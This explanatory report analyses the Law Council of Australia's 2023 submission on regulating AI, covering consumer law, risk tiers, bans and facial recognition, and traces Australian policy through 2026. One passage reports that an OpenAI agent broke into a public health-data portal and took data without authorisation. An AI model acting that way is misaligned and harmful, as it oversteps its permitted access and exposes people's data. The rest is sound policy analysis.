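# The Law Council of Australia's 2023 submission on safe and responsible AI

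## The 2023 consultation, the Law Council's answer and the government's decisions

On 1 June 2023 the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources published "Safe and Responsible AI in Australia" (the Discussion Paper), which asked the public whether the country needed new rules for artificial intelligence. The Law Council of Australia, the national body of the legal profession, replied on 17 August with a submission of the same title, in 169 numbered paragraphs. The Law Council wanted stronger regulation, mostly through changes to existing statutes, with new laws for particular problems. It opposed an AI Act, meaning a single comprehensive statute on AI such as the European Union's. More than three years later Australia still has no such Act, though in November 2026 the government announced that it would legislate for the developers of the most advanced models.

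### Who the Law Council is

The Law Council dates from 1933. Its members are 16 law societies and bar associations from the states and territories, plus Law Firms Australia. In 2023 it said it acted through them for more than 90,000 lawyers, and by May 2024 it put the figure above 104,000. The later figure comes from the Law Council of Australia's *Inquiry into the opportunities and impacts of the uptake of artificial intelligence* (2024), a separate submission to a Senate committee, which reprints the whole 2023 submission as an appendix.

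Four of the Law Council's 17 member bodies helped to prepare the 2023 submission: the law societies of New South Wales, Queensland and South Australia, and the Law Institute of Victoria. The Law Council also thanked its Futures Committee and five committees of its Business Law Section, which cover competition and consumer law, digital commerce, intellectual property, media and communications, and privacy. The list includes no bar association and no committee on human rights or criminal law. This may partly explain why so much of the text concerns regulatory cost, competition and the burden on business, although it also has firm passages on human rights.

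### The Discussion Paper

As Minister for Industry and Science, Ed Husic launched the paper with a media release, *Safe and responsible AI*, in which he described the safe use of AI as a balancing act. Australia already had some safeguards, and Husic thought it right to ask whether they were fit for purpose. The Australian Government therefore gave the paper the narrow aim of finding gaps in the existing arrangements and identifying mechanisms that might fill them. It interpreted "mechanisms" broadly, counting standards, tools and business practices as well as regulation.

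It also left out many issues, including effects on the labour market, national security, purely military uses and intellectual property. The Law Council took up intellectual property. It noted in paragraph 166 that copyright would go to a separate ministerial roundtable under the Attorney-General, and complained in paragraph 167 that nobody had yet given detailed policy attention to the use of copyright material in training AI models. It asked for that work to happen quickly.

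Cornwalls' *Mind the Gap*, a law firm's note on the consultation, reproduces all 20 questions. The first is about definitions, the next three are about gaps in the law, non-regulatory measures and coordination across government, and the fifth is about which foreign measures would suit Australia. Questions 6 to 11 cover what the Department called target areas, including whether government and business should face different rules, where transparency matters most, and whether to ban some uses of AI. The next two are about the effect of bans on trade and about the system for checking that products meet standards. The last seven are all about a risk-based approach, in which regulatory duties grow with the harm that a use of AI could cause. The Department had already drafted a model of this approach.

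The Department first asked for answers by 26 July, then extended the consultation to 4 August. The Law Council's submission is dated almost two weeks later and follows its own list of subjects rather than the order of the Department's questions.

The Department said that in 2023 Australia had no statute designed to regulate AI but several that could apply to it. *An AI balancing act* (Mellis and Thomas, 2023), a guide for clients of the law firm MinterEllison, gives examples. Some laws apply across the economy. The Privacy Act 1988 governs the personal information that goes into an AI system, and the Australian Consumer Law (ACL), the national consumer protection statute in Schedule 2 to the Competition and Consumer Act 2010, governs AI sold as a consumer product. Other laws apply to one sector, such as the Therapeutic Goods Act 1989, which covers software that works as a medical device.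 The only other rules were soft law, meaning voluntary codes, principles and standards that no court or regulator enforces. The main one was the AI Ethics Framework of November 2019, which has eight principles for designing and using AI responsibly.

The Department then set out possible responses on a scale from voluntary to compulsory. In a second part of their guide, Mellis and Thomas list more than a dozen, from public education and industry codes to legislation and bans. Several could start as voluntary and become binding later. The most developed was a draft scheme with three levels of risk, which Mallesons' *Have your say on the regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Australia*, another law firm's guide, sets out in detail:

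| Level | Expected impact | Conditions of use | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Minor; limited, reversible or brief | Basic self-assessment, a general explanation, user training | Spam filters, chess computers |
| Medium | High; ongoing and difficult to reverse | Detailed self-assessment, plain-language notices, further risk management | First assessment of a business borrower's creditworthiness; chatbots that direct people to emergency services |
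| High | Very high; systemic, irreversible or perpetual | Impact assessment reviewed by outside experts, published explanations, further risk management | Surgical robots, real-time decisions in self-driving cars |

The examples in the top tier were physical machines that can kill. Software for hiring and evaluating employees was in the medium tier, where an organisation would assess itself. The European Union's proposed Act put recruitment systems in its high-risk class, so the Australian scheme, though similar in outline, would have treated some of the same products more lightly. The Law Council called the three tiers prudent.

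### What the Law Council asked for

The submission sets out the core of the Law Council's position in paragraphs 3 to 7. The Law Council argued that the risks of AI justified "a strengthened and precautionary approach", but only where there was evidence that existing laws fell short. Parliament should then extend current legislation and, where necessary, pass new laws aimed at specific problems, since a voluntary code would not be enough. A taskforce drawn from several departments should advise the government, follow developments abroad and coordinate federal and state agencies. The Law Council did not yet recommend any foreign regulatory model. It wanted urgent action on the collection of biometric data, including automated facial recognition; "social scoring", in which a system rates citizens' conduct; and fakes and scams made with AI. It also wanted comprehensive reform of automated decision-making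 (ADM), the use of a computer system to make, or help make, a decision about a person, with or without AI. A royal commission had reported the month before on Robodebt, the government's unlawful automated scheme for raising welfare debts.

Much of the submission concerns when the law should intervene. Ex ante regulation sets rules that a company must meet before harm occurs, whereas liability and penalties apply afterwards. In paragraph 36, the Law Council warned that ex ante rules are hard to write for a fast-moving industry, because regulators cannot confidently tell harmful conduct from harmless or useful conduct, and the rules may soon be out of date. For most uses, it preferred an approach it called "detect and respond" in paragraph 55, which means monitoring how systems behave and relying on compensation and penalties to make companies careful. This preference is in some tension with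 the call for precaution near the start of the submission's summary of its position, and that tension recurs in much of what follows.

The Law Council discussed how new rules should define AI in paragraphs 8 to 14, and its main concern was trade. It wanted Australian definitions to be broadly consistent with those of the United Kingdom and the European Union, because a mismatch might deter major trading partners from dealing with Australian businesses and consumers. The British government had described AI by two characteristics, adaptivity and autonomy. The European Parliament's draft of June 2023 covered machine-based systems that operate with some autonomy and produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that affect physical or virtual surroundings.

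The Law Council added its own requirements. The wording had to be flexible and technology-neutral, because nobody could forecast what large language models would be capable of over the next decade. It should also cover robots, particularly autonomous systems that work without real-time human supervision, and the government should review it regularly.

The British and European definitions cover slightly different systems. A program that applies one fixed formula to every case does not adapt, so it would probably fall outside the British definition and perhaps the European one. The Department used the term more broadly, as Cornwalls note, to cover systems ranging from simple rules-based algorithms to neural networks. The difference matters because a fixed formula can do serious damage when a government agency applies it to thousands of people. The Law Council addressed this by treating ADM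 as a separate subject, so that safeguards for people affected by automated decisions would not depend on whether the software counted as AI.

A second difficulty, which the submission does not address directly, is that technology-neutral law, if applied strictly, has very little need for a definition of AI. Such law regulates an act or outcome whatever technology produced it, and in paragraph 28 the Law Council made this a key principle for any new regulation. A ban on discrimination in lending, for instance, applies however the lender reached the decision, so it does not need to define AI. A definition is needed only for duties that apply specifically to AI, like the duty to label AI-generated content that the Law Council proposed in paragraph 80.

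### Government policy from 2024 to 2026

The government first replied on 17 January 2024, in *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response*. Almost all submitters had wanted it to act, and they broadly agreed that voluntary commitments were not enough for systems capable of causing harm. Industry groups preferred to strengthen existing laws, while consumer and academic groups were more likely to ask for new laws or an AI Act. The Law Council agreed with industry groups on the form of legislation, but in paragraph 44 of its submission it also asked for mandatory standards and for bans on uses that carry unacceptable risks.

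The Australian Government accepted that existing laws did not adequately prevent harms from AI, and that in high-risk settings some of those harms could be irreversible. It promised to consider binding safeguards for organisations that develop or use AI in those settings, and to leave low-risk uses largely unimpeded. It did not decide whether to put the safeguards in existing statutes or a new one. Submitters had identified at least ten bodies of law that might need updating or clarifying, which gives some support to the Law Council's preferred route but also shows how much work it would involve. In the meantime, the government promised a voluntary AI Safety Standard, talks with industry about labelling AI-generated material, and a temporary expert advisory group. The group resembles the taskforce in the Law Council's submission, but many others had also asked for an advisory body, so the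 resemblance is not evidence of the Law Council's influence.

In September 2024, the Australian Government proposed ten binding duties for high-risk AI, known as the mandatory guardrails, in a further paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*. The government wrote that the consultations had shown the regulatory system was "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI, which was stronger language than it had used in January. According to JWS (2024), a law firm, the government meant the guardrails to work alongside the European Union's Act and Canada's proposed one, and asked the public which uses of AI Australia should ban.

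The National AI Plan of 2 December 2025 ended that line of policy, with no AI Act and no mandatory guardrails. This was a mixed result relative to the Law Council's 2023 submission. The Law Council had opposed an AI Act but wanted other changes to the law instead, including mandatory standards for AI.

In July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a new Office of AI within the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, as AdNews reported in *Copyright move unlikely in Office of AI announcement* (2026). The Citizen's *Australia to create Office of AI to shape national artificial intelligence rules* (2026) describes the office's job as coordinating the country's response to AI. Copyright was still in dispute three years after the Discussion Paper had set it aside. AI companies were pressing for access to large amounts of content for training, but the government had consistently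 refused them an exemption, and AdNews expected no change.

Policy changed again after an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public health-data portal, on 18 June 2026 and took information without authorisation. OpenAI did not tell the government until September. On 10 November, The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported, Albanese announced a safety regulator and legislated standards for every company that develops the most advanced, or "frontier", AI models and wants to operate in Australia. It was unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law. A government inquiry recommended considering changes to the law, including the criminal law, and Albanese accepted all its recommendations.

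EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) counts six duties in the plan, including security controls throughout a model's development and use, risk assessments and rapid reporting of incidents. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* adds third-party evaluation of models and continuing disclosure of each company's safety framework. These are ex ante rules, the kind the government had declined to impose on high-risk uses eleven months earlier, but they would bind only a small group of companies. A bank that screens borrowers with AI, or an agency that automates its decisions, would be covered only if it also developed frontier models. The government has not yet detailed the penalties, and EconoTimes reported that it had set no date for introducing the legislation.

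## Whether existing law is enough, and the case against a single AI Act

The Law Council opposed an AI Act because it thought that most of Australia's existing laws could deal with AI, some after amendment, and that the government could find and fix the gaps one at a time.

### The test for new law

Taken together, paragraphs 18, 29, 38, 39 and 49 of the Law Council of Australia's submission form a test for when to change the law on AI. The government should start with a harm that AI is causing or is likely to cause, and ask whether existing law already deals with it. If not, Parliament should amend that law, and pass a new law aimed at the specific problem only if amendment is not enough. Much of this comes from principles of good regulation that Australian governments had already agreed on. Under those principles, officials compare the costs and benefits of several options, and restrict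 competition only if nothing else will achieve the objective. The Law Council added compliance with Australia's human rights treaties.

This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a new rule, which seems to conflict with the call for precaution. The two are compatible if that person has to prove a gap in the law rather than harm that has already happened. A lawyer can often show that a statute fails to cover a foreseeable harm before anyone suffers it, and paragraph 39 allows for harms that are only likely. But the Law Council also wanted more facts about harm than the Discussion Paper offered. In paragraph 135 it suggested a market study by the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the national consumer and competition regulator, and preferred one without a six-month deadline. Waiting for a study of the whole AI sector before legislating would not be a very precautionary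 approach.

The Law Council also objected to relying on voluntary codes alone. It accepted in paragraph 34 that their flexibility suits a technology whose risks are still unclear, but thought the same flexibility brought greater uncertainty and too little accountability. Codes work only if companies adopt and follow them, so they are a poor answer to serious harm that companies have little incentive to prevent. The Law Council still wanted the government to publish guidelines for the private sector in the short term, because businesses were already using AI.

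If a new law proved necessary, the Law Council wanted it to cover a whole industry or a class of high-risk applications, not just the "large" or "major" providers. ChatGPT had shown how quickly a product could grow. A small provider can also do grave harm to one person, and may lack the money or incentive to adopt the voluntary safeguards that bigger firms have. The frontier-model rules that Albanese announced in November 2026 select companies by the capability of their models, but will probably cover only a few large developers in practice. The Law Council's position does not rule this out, since it allowed for rules based on size where there were "clear and compelling reasons", and few small firms can afford to train such models.

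### Consumer law

The submission applies this test most fully to the ACL, in paragraphs 133 to 142. Section 18 prohibits misleading or deceptive conduct in trade or commerce. The ACCC had already enforced the ACL's rules on misleading conduct against Trivago, a hotel price comparison website whose algorithm misled consumers about room rates. Trivago had to pay $44.7 million in 2022. The Law Council of Australia's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2024), a submission to the Treasury's review of how the ACL applies to AI, also mentions the case.

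A company can breach section 18 without meaning to mislead anyone. The review's final report, the Australian Treasury's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2025), gives the example of a small business that pays $1,000 a month for a chatbot to answer its customers. If the chatbot misleads them, the business is liable even if it acted honestly and reasonably. But the business is also a consumer of the chatbot, because the ACL's guarantees cover most business purchases under $100,000. It can seek a remedy from the supplier if the malfunction means the chatbot was not fit for its purpose.

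Section 23 makes unfair terms in standard-form contracts void, and since November 2023 companies that use such terms have also faced penalties. The Law Council had in mind clauses that exclude an AI provider's liability for its own negligence, and opaque consents to the use of customer data. The consumer guarantees require goods to be of acceptable quality and suppliers of services to use due care and skill. Under Part 3-5, a manufacturer is liable if someone is injured because its goods are less safe than people are generally entitled to expect. The Law Council thought AI developers could count as manufacturers.

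The Law Council said only that these provisions appeared capable of applying to some AI products, and that this was difficult to judge in the abstract. Still, hardly any of them depend on how a product works, which is probably the submission's best evidence for building on existing law.

### The bad driver and the downloaded program

The Law Council also looked for places where the law might fail. One example, taken from a 2022 article by Mark Giancaspro, involves car insurance. A driver picks a policy and fills in a form on an insurer's website. The insurer's software works out the driver's risk profile and premium and generates a smart contract, which carries out its own terms automatically on a blockchain. The insurer means to cover only reliable drivers. A human agent would have refused this applicant, but the software searches the internet, finds impressive social or professional achievements,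 and classes the applicant as reliable for that reason, without regard to driving history.

The insurer might try to escape the policy through the doctrine of mistake, which lets courts undo some contracts made under a serious misunderstanding. But it is hard to say what the misunderstanding was, because both sides meant to make an insurance contract and did, and the software reached a decision as the insurer had programmed it to. No rational insurer would have made the same decision, but that does not clearly fit any existing category of legal mistake. This seemed absurd to the Law Council, which asked the government to clarify who is liable when AI does not perform as expected and somebody loses money.

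The result is less absurd than it looks, because the insurer chose the software and could have limited what it took into account. In its submission to the Treasury, the Law Council cited a case in which Air Canada had to honour a refund policy that its chatbot had invented, and accepted that a business remains responsible for the results of the technology it chooses to use. On that view, the bad driver's policy should stand. It is more worrying if the same software turns down a careful driver whose career has gone badly. The doctrine of mistake cannot help that driver, who has no contract. Nor would the ACL apply, because financial products such as insurance come under parallel provisions in another statute, which the Australian Treasury left out of its review.

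The other hard case is the meaning of "goods". Under the ACL, goods include computer software. The state and territory Sale of Goods Acts, which add basic terms about quality to contracts of sale, have no such wording. In *Gammasonics v Comrad* (2010), the New South Wales Supreme Court suggested that software was not goods under that state's Act if the buyer received it only as a download. A 1983 case suggests that software on a storage device could be goods. A buyer may therefore have statutory protection for a program on a disk but not for the same program downloaded from the internet.

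Most ordinary consumers can rely on the ACL instead, so the gap mainly affects businesses. Suppose a hospital pays $2 million for diagnostic software. It is probably not a "consumer" under the ACL, because the price is above $100,000 and people do not ordinarily buy such software for household use. If it downloads the program, it may not have bought "goods" under the state Act either, and would have to rely largely on its contract. This example supports the Law Council's method, because the gap is old, narrow and common to all software, so an AI Act would be the wrong place to fix it. Changing a few words in the definition of goods would be enough, although every state and territory would have to pass the change.

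The Law Council may have been too confident about the ACL, however. It treated AI as software that people obtain through websites or downloads, but many people send questions to a model running on the developer's computers. That looks more like a service, and Part 3-5 covers only goods. In a 2016 case against the games company Valve, the Federal Court confirmed that downloaded software is goods, but the Australian Treasury notes that items bundled with it, such as non-executable data, may not be. A language model consists largely of trained parameters, which are numbers that do nothing until a program reads them, so a supplier could argue that the most important part of its product is not goods.

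The Law Council also saw a gap in the law on critical infrastructure. It expected operators to use much more AI in the coming years, and wrote in paragraph 165 that the current legislation did not sufficiently address that growth. It did not name a provision or describe a failure, so the claim does not meet the Law Council's own standard of evidence.

### The Treasury's findings

Treasury officials consulted the public in late 2024, and in their final report found the ACL generally well adapted to AI. They saw no need for new ACCC powers, and thought Australian consumers had similar protection to those in the European Union, Britain and Singapore, and in some cases better. They did identify some possible amendments:

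- The definition of goods could expressly mention digital products.
- The definition of manufacturer could expressly include the makers of such products.
- A manufacturer can currently defend itself by showing that a defect did not exist when it supplied the goods. That defence may need rewording for products like smart fridges, which the manufacturer can make less safe through a later software update.

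The Australian Treasury decided against a separate legal category for digital products, which British law has. A new category would require courts to sort mixed products among three categories instead of two. In the Treasury's media release *Review confirms consumer law protects Australians in the age of artificial intelligence* (2025), the government called the possible amendments "a handful of minor changes". It promised to consult the states and territories and to make the changes "when appropriate".

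The Australian Treasury's main finding largely supports the Law Council's approach to consumer law, although the evidence is thinner than that finding implies. Treasury rejected several larger changes because it found no evidence that the existing law was failing, but it acknowledged that courts had rarely considered some parts of the ACL. Nobody had yet tested Part 3-5 in a case about psychological harm. Some submitters worried about chatbots that encourage self-harm, and the statutory definition of personal injury excludes mental impairment short of a recognised psychiatric illness. Treasury responded that courts might still allow such claims in an appropriate case.

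Consumers may also struggle to enforce the rights they have. A customer who wants a refund has to show only that the product malfunctioned, but one who sues for damages must also prove that the malfunction caused the loss, and the evidence may be inside a model that the company regards as valuable intellectual property. In a 2023 survey covering products of every kind, 31% of consumers who had recently had a problem and acted on it had not yet resolved it, and only 23% had resolved it directly with the business. The European Commission had proposed presuming, in some circumstances, that a defendant's fault caused an AI system's failure. The Treasury saw too little evidence that Australia needed such a presumption, and left detailed work on burdens of proof outside its review.

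The Law Council did not support the European presumption either. It told the Treasury that an Australian Human Rights Commission proposal, which it had previously supported, deserved closer examination. Under that proposal, courts would presume that a company responsible for a decision is liable for it, however the company made the decision. This would help customers who do not know whom to blame more than it would help those who cannot show what went wrong. The Law Council also saw benefits in product safety standards for AI, which the Treasury did not think necessary yet.

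The Law Council's members disagreed about whether the ACL was adequate for AI. Some said it was already poorly suited to AI and would remain so unless amended. The Competition and Consumer Committee thought the ACL's general wording could cover AI, and that consumers who found it hard to apply needed education first. The Law Council listed several options for dealing with any gaps and uncertainty, but told the Treasury that it had not had time to consult its members properly and settle on one.

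### One statute or many

In paragraphs 43 to 46 the Law Council argued that AI raises too many different issues for a uniform approach, and that other countries had not agreed on a model for Australia to copy. It also predicted that an AI Act would need significant revision in the short to medium term, because the technology would change, manufacturers would build AI into more products, and people would change their minds about which uses were acceptable.

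Rapid change is a weak reason to prefer many statutes to one. If a new kind of AI disrupts a rule that appears in ten Acts, Parliament must amend all ten, and by January 2024 submitters had named at least ten bodies of law that might need changes. A single Act also need not go out of date quickly, because Parliament can state general duties in it and let a minister update the list of systems they cover. In paragraph 137, the Law Council described a similar power in a draft bill on online misinformation, which would have let the minister add new types of digital platform. Rapid change is a better reason to avoid detailed rules, which can go out of date in any statute.

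The spread of AI into ordinary products is a better reason not to have a single AI Act. Once cars, fridges and accounting software all contain AI, an Act that applied to AI in general would cover a large part of the economy and overlap with the laws on each product. It would also apply to both surgical robots and spam filters, which have little in common that matters to a regulator.

Testing a system before release, keeping records and naming a person responsible for it are much the same duties whatever the product. Australia's general laws mostly provide remedies after harm has happened. If Parliament wrote these duties separately into each statute, it would risk the duplication and fragmentation that the Law Council warned about in paragraphs 23 and 138. This is the strongest argument for a single Act, and the Law Council does not answer it in paragraphs 43 to 46.

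### Other countries and the taskforce

The Law Council wanted Australian rules to be compatible with those abroad, particularly in Britain and the European Union. Australian businesses mostly use AI that others have developed, and unusual local rules could put them at a disadvantage. The fixed costs of compliance would also be a greater burden for new firms than for large established ones. But the European Union was writing one comprehensive Act, while Britain was asking its existing regulators to apply a common set of principles, so Australia could not copy the form of both. It could still adopt the features that the Law Council listed as common to different countries' approaches: general principles, priority for riskier uses, continued reliance on existing law, and technical standards. Australia could do this with or without an AI Act, so the case for compatibility does not determine whether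 it should have one. The Law Council also hoped that regulation would help Australians become developers of AI, but did not explain how.

The proposed taskforce would have had 18 months to watch how binding laws in the European Union and China, and softer rules in Singapore and the United States, worked in practice. Meanwhile, it would have reviewed federal and state laws for gaps and consulted lawyers and technical experts. It could then have recommended legislation and said how urgently it was needed.

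Eighteen months was too short for the taskforce to see many of the effects of Europe's AI Act. If the taskforce had started when the Law Council wrote its submission, it would have finished in February 2025. The European Parliament adopted the Act only in March 2024, and the Act was not due to apply in full until about two years after it came into force. The taskforce could still have studied the text and watched companies prepare.

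Yet in paragraph 90 the Law Council warned that Australia would lag behind if it monitored other countries for too long. The two passages conflict less than they seem to, because the warning was about staying out of international policy work while others shaped it, and a taskforce could watch and take part at the same time. The Law Council also wanted earlier action on problems the government had already identified. But it set no date for legislation, and a government reluctant to legislate can easily extend a period of observation. In February 2024 the government appointed an expert group for less than five months, and that May the Law Council asked for longer-term arrangements. The government did not announce binding standards for frontier developers until more than three years after the submission.

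### Rival views and the Law Council's position in 2024

Some academics wanted more reform than the Law Council did, but still preferred to work through existing branches of law. Researchers at the University of New South Wales's UNSW Allens Hub (2023) questioned whether the law needed to define AI, since definitions tend to become obsolete. They proposed changes to consumer, discrimination, administrative and privacy law, possibly after a review by a law reform commission. Consumer groups gave the Treasury the kind of evidence that the Law Council's test requires. According to the Justice and Equity Centre's *Submission to Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law*, the joint response that the Centre signed described emerging harms in several industries, including energy retailing. Within the Law Council, the Law Institute of Victoria wanted one dedicated AI regulator for consumer and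 financial services.

In November 2024 the Senate's Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence went further and recommended a dedicated Act for high-risk uses of AI across the whole economy. In its submission to the committee that May, the Law Council had repeated that a single statute like the European one was not appropriate for Australia, though it thought the government could borrow from the European work on levels of risk.

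By October the Law Council's position had changed. The government had offered three ways to enact the mandatory guardrails: through existing laws, through a new framework statute with amendments to existing laws, or through a whole-of-economy AI Act. The Law Council preferred the framework statute. In its news item *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for Artificial Intelligence (AI) in High-risk Settings* (2024), it also supported the guardrails as an alternative to a comprehensive Act "at this early stage". It saw merit in limiting AI-specific laws to high-risk and general-purpose systems until more evidence was available. It also agreed with the government's emphasis on prevention, according to its summary of the submission, *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024).

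The Act that the Senate committee recommended was much closer to the framework statute than to the Law Council's 2023 position, since both the Act and the framework statute would have been new laws about AI. The Law Council questioned why Treasury assumed in its review that existing laws were the right place to regulate AI, when the government had not yet chosen among the three options. The National AI Plan of December 2025 adopted neither the framework statute nor the committee's Act.

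## Regulation by level of risk, with bans and labels

The Law Council's preference for existing statutes left open how strict the rules should be for each use of AI. It largely agreed with the Department of Industry, Science and Resources that duties should grow with risk. In paragraph 91 of its submission, the Law Council wrote that the Department's three tiers seemed prudent, were consistent with what other countries were doing, and kept regulation in proportion to the concern behind it. The Law Council also thought that each tool's risk could help the government decide what to regulate first.

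### The three tiers and their critics

The Department's draft sorted AI systems into tiers by how serious and long-lasting their effects were. Systems with minor effects that were brief or reversible went in the low tier. In paragraph 147 the Law Council linked the tiers to advice from the Productivity Commission, the government's economic research body. The Commission thought low-risk innovations could benefit from "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies try out products under relaxed rules, and complex and more dangerous systems from detailed rules prepared in advance.

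A harm can be severe but brief, however. Weatherall, Bednarz and colleagues (2023), in *ADM+S submission to the Safe and responsible AI in Australia discussion paper*, asked whether such a harm would count as low-risk. They gave the example of someone who loses welfare payments. The harm looks reversible because the agency can restore the payments, but by then the person may have missed rent and become homeless.

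A company that classifies its own system also has an incentive to choose a low tier, since that means less work. Weatherall and colleagues suggested treating certain uses as high-risk by default and letting a company keep a written justification for a lower rating. Because of this incentive, Reset.Tech Australia's *Response to the Safe and Responsible AI in Australia discussion paper* (2023) recommends that regulators or legislators write the classification criteria. The Law Council wanted regulators to be able to verify companies' risk management, but did not say who should make the final decision on a system's tier.

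Electronic Frontiers Australia (2023), a digital rights group, and Reset.Tech both wanted an extra category for unacceptable risks, which the law would prohibit. The Law Council called three tiers prudent, but in paragraph 44 it asked for much the same extra category, which would make four.

The Gradient Institute, which also answered the consultation, raised the more basic objection that the draft would not target controls at the risks of each application in its context and ignored the dangers of the most capable models. It preferred to deal with particular applications through existing law and to develop new standards for frontier models. Australian policy at the end of 2026 looks more like the Institute's approach than the three tiers.

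### Numbers affected and the size of the provider

The Law Council was wary of measuring risk by the number of people a system affects. It wrote in paragraph 51 that an impact on one person can be major or critical, for instance if it breaches that person's fundamental rights. A face-matching system that sends one innocent man to prison is dangerous even if it makes no other mistake. But the number of people affected does matter when each harm is small. A billing system that overcharges a million people by $10 does $10 million of damage, which a regulator would ignore if it looked only at the effect on each customer.

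The Law Council gave five reasons against rules aimed only at large providers. Small products can grow quickly, their customers need protection too, and small firms may have fewer voluntary safeguards. Any size threshold may also be arbitrary, and regulators may lack the information to tell who meets it. Finally, such rules would distort competition. They could discourage companies from offering products in Australia, or push customers towards smaller products that are more likely to cause harm.

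Rules that ignore a company's size can also distort competition, as the Law Council recognised in paragraph 146. Part of the cost of compliance does not depend on how much a company sells. Suppose every provider must pay $500,000 for an audit. That is 10 cents per customer for a company with 5 million customers, but $10 for one with 50,000. The small company may decide not to enter the market, and the established one keeps its position.

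Tiers of risk ease this problem for small firms with harmless products, which have to do little to comply, but not for small firms that make something dangerous. The Law Council proposed guidance and education for small businesses, and suggested that the main companies behind an AI application should help them with risk assessments.

### Detect and respond

Detect and respond, the Law Council's preferred approach for most uses of AI, resembles cyber security standards that put much of the effort into noticing problems quickly. In paragraph 56 the Law Council listed four conditions under which restriction in advance may be unnecessary:

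- Prompt detection of any significant harm is likely.
- Money is an appropriate remedy for the people affected.
- Penalties are substantial.
- Recovery of damages or penalties is likely enough to give companies a reason to reduce the risk.

Paragraph 57 adds two measures to support these conditions. Each company would assess the risk of harm from its own system, and transparency rules would make it easier to notice harm and trace it to a particular company's AI. A company might have to disclose that it had done a risk assessment, but not necessarily what was in it, which would make it hard for outsiders to spot a careless assessment.

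This approach works well for overcharged subscriptions. Suppose a streaming service's billing software overcharges 200,000 customers by $5 a month for three months. Each customer loses $15 and the company gains $3 million. The charge appears on every bank statement, so somebody will probably notice, and a refund repairs nearly all the harm. The company has a known address and assets that a court can reach. Few customers would sue over $15, so the case has to come from a regulator or a class action. If such a case is brought only one time in four, the company has little financial reason to fix the software unless it expects a case to cost it more than $12 million. Trivago had to pay $44.7 million, which shows that Australian penalties can be large enough.

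A cloned-voice scam is much harder to deal with. In paragraph 74, the Law Council described a voicemail that seems to come from a family member and asks for money or keys. Suppose a man hears his daughter's voice asking for $8,000 and sends it. He may discover the fraud when he talks to her the next day, and a refund would repair most of the loss. But somebody has to pay the refund, and the Law Council accepted in paragraph 77 that it was far from clear that anyone could find the person who used the fake. Even a large penalty would do little to deter a scammer who does not expect to be found. The Law Council added that some fakes might not come to light quickly, and that others serve political propaganda, which may cause no loss to any particular person.

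The law can instead put duties on companies that are easy to find. In paragraph 78, the Law Council proposed technical means of detecting fakes and duties to take them down. Parliament later took a similar approach to scams. The Scams Prevention Framework Act 2025 allows the government to require banks, phone companies and digital platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent and disrupt scams, whatever technology the scammer uses.

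### How precautionary the approach is

Precaution in regulation usually means acting against a serious or irreversible harm before anyone can fully prove it. The Law Council did not define the word, but in paragraph 21 it argued that experience with social media and privacy had shown the need for a precautionary approach, especially when a technology is changing fast and nobody knows its limits. It added that citizens knew far less about AI systems than the companies did, and often could not afford to challenge them.

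Precaution is compatible with the Law Council's demand for evidence of a gap in the law. It can also coexist with detect and respond if the law uses the four conditions to choose between them, restricting a use in advance whenever one condition fails. But this depends on predictions, and nobody knows whether a new system's harms will come to light promptly. A precautionary regulator would treat that doubt as a reason to restrict the system, but the Law Council presumed the opposite in paragraph 55, writing that restriction in advance was not justified "in most cases".

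The Law Council was precautionary about a short list of AI uses, and for most others it was prepared to wait for harm to appear and then respond. Its own reasons for precaution also weaken the case for this detect-and-respond approach. People who do not know that an AI system has judged them cannot report the harm, and people who cannot afford a lawyer are unlikely to recover damages.

The Australian Government's interim response of January 2024 is evidence against waiting for harm before acting, at least for high-risk uses. The government found that existing laws did not adequately prevent harm. It also thought that responses after harm had occurred needed more work, and that the speed and scale of AI made harms worse. The finding does not rule out a detect-and-respond approach altogether, because deterrence prevents some harm, but a refund or a fine cannot undo an irreversible injury.

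The government later dropped the mandatory guardrails. Electronic Frontiers Australia objected that serious harms could spread undetected before any regulator acted, and that regulators such as the privacy commissioner's office were already stretched. Detecting harms and responding to them requires well-funded regulators at least as much as restricting AI in advance does, because it relies on regulators to find the harms.

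### Manipulation and social scoring

The Law Council wanted to control a short list of AI uses in advance, starting with those that the European Union's draft Act would ban. These included AI that manipulates people through subliminal techniques and AI that exploits the weaknesses of vulnerable groups, such as children or people with disabilities. The Law Council called these practices and social scoring "clearly egregious", and thought Australian law did not protect people adequately against all of them. Weatherall and colleagues were less ready to propose particular bans and first wanted a wide public discussion that included the groups most affected.

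Social scoring uses AI surveillance to judge people against a moral or social standard, and uses the result as a kind of currency. The Law Council considered it a fundamental violation of the right to privacy and reputation, and warned in paragraph 69 of "punishment without crime". It accepted credit scores, which also turn personal information into a number that affects how companies treat someone. However, Part IIIA of the Privacy Act limits what information can be used and how, and lenders use the score to decide whether to lend.

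The insurer's software in the Law Council's example of the bad driver would come closer to social scoring if it refused a careful driver for having an unimpressive career, even though a private company would be doing so for an ordinary commercial reason.

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and the bans have applied since February 2025. The ban on social scoring covers companies as well as public bodies. It applies when a score based on social behaviour or personal characteristics leads to treatment that is disproportionate or unrelated to the context the data came from. The bans on manipulation and exploitation apply only if significant harm results or is reasonably likely.

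Australia has no equivalent ban on social scoring, and the government dropped the guardrails proposal without prohibiting any use of AI. Privacy, discrimination and consumer law may stop a scoring scheme, but only if it breaks one of their general rules.

### Facial recognition

The Law Council was worried that Australian police had adopted facial recognition without a suitable legal framework. The federal police and three state forces had used the services of Clearview AI, a company with a database of faces taken from social media. In 2019 a parliamentary committee sent back a bill on the federal government's own face-matching services because the bill lacked privacy and human rights safeguards. The bill lapsed in 2022, but the government still advertised the services on its website in 2023.

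The Law Council supported, in principle, a dedicated law on facial recognition. Until one was in place, it thought Australia should consider pausing the technology's use in high-risk areas of decision-making, as the Australian Human Rights Commission had recommended in 2021. It was particularly concerned about police misidentifying people, partly because of algorithmic bias.

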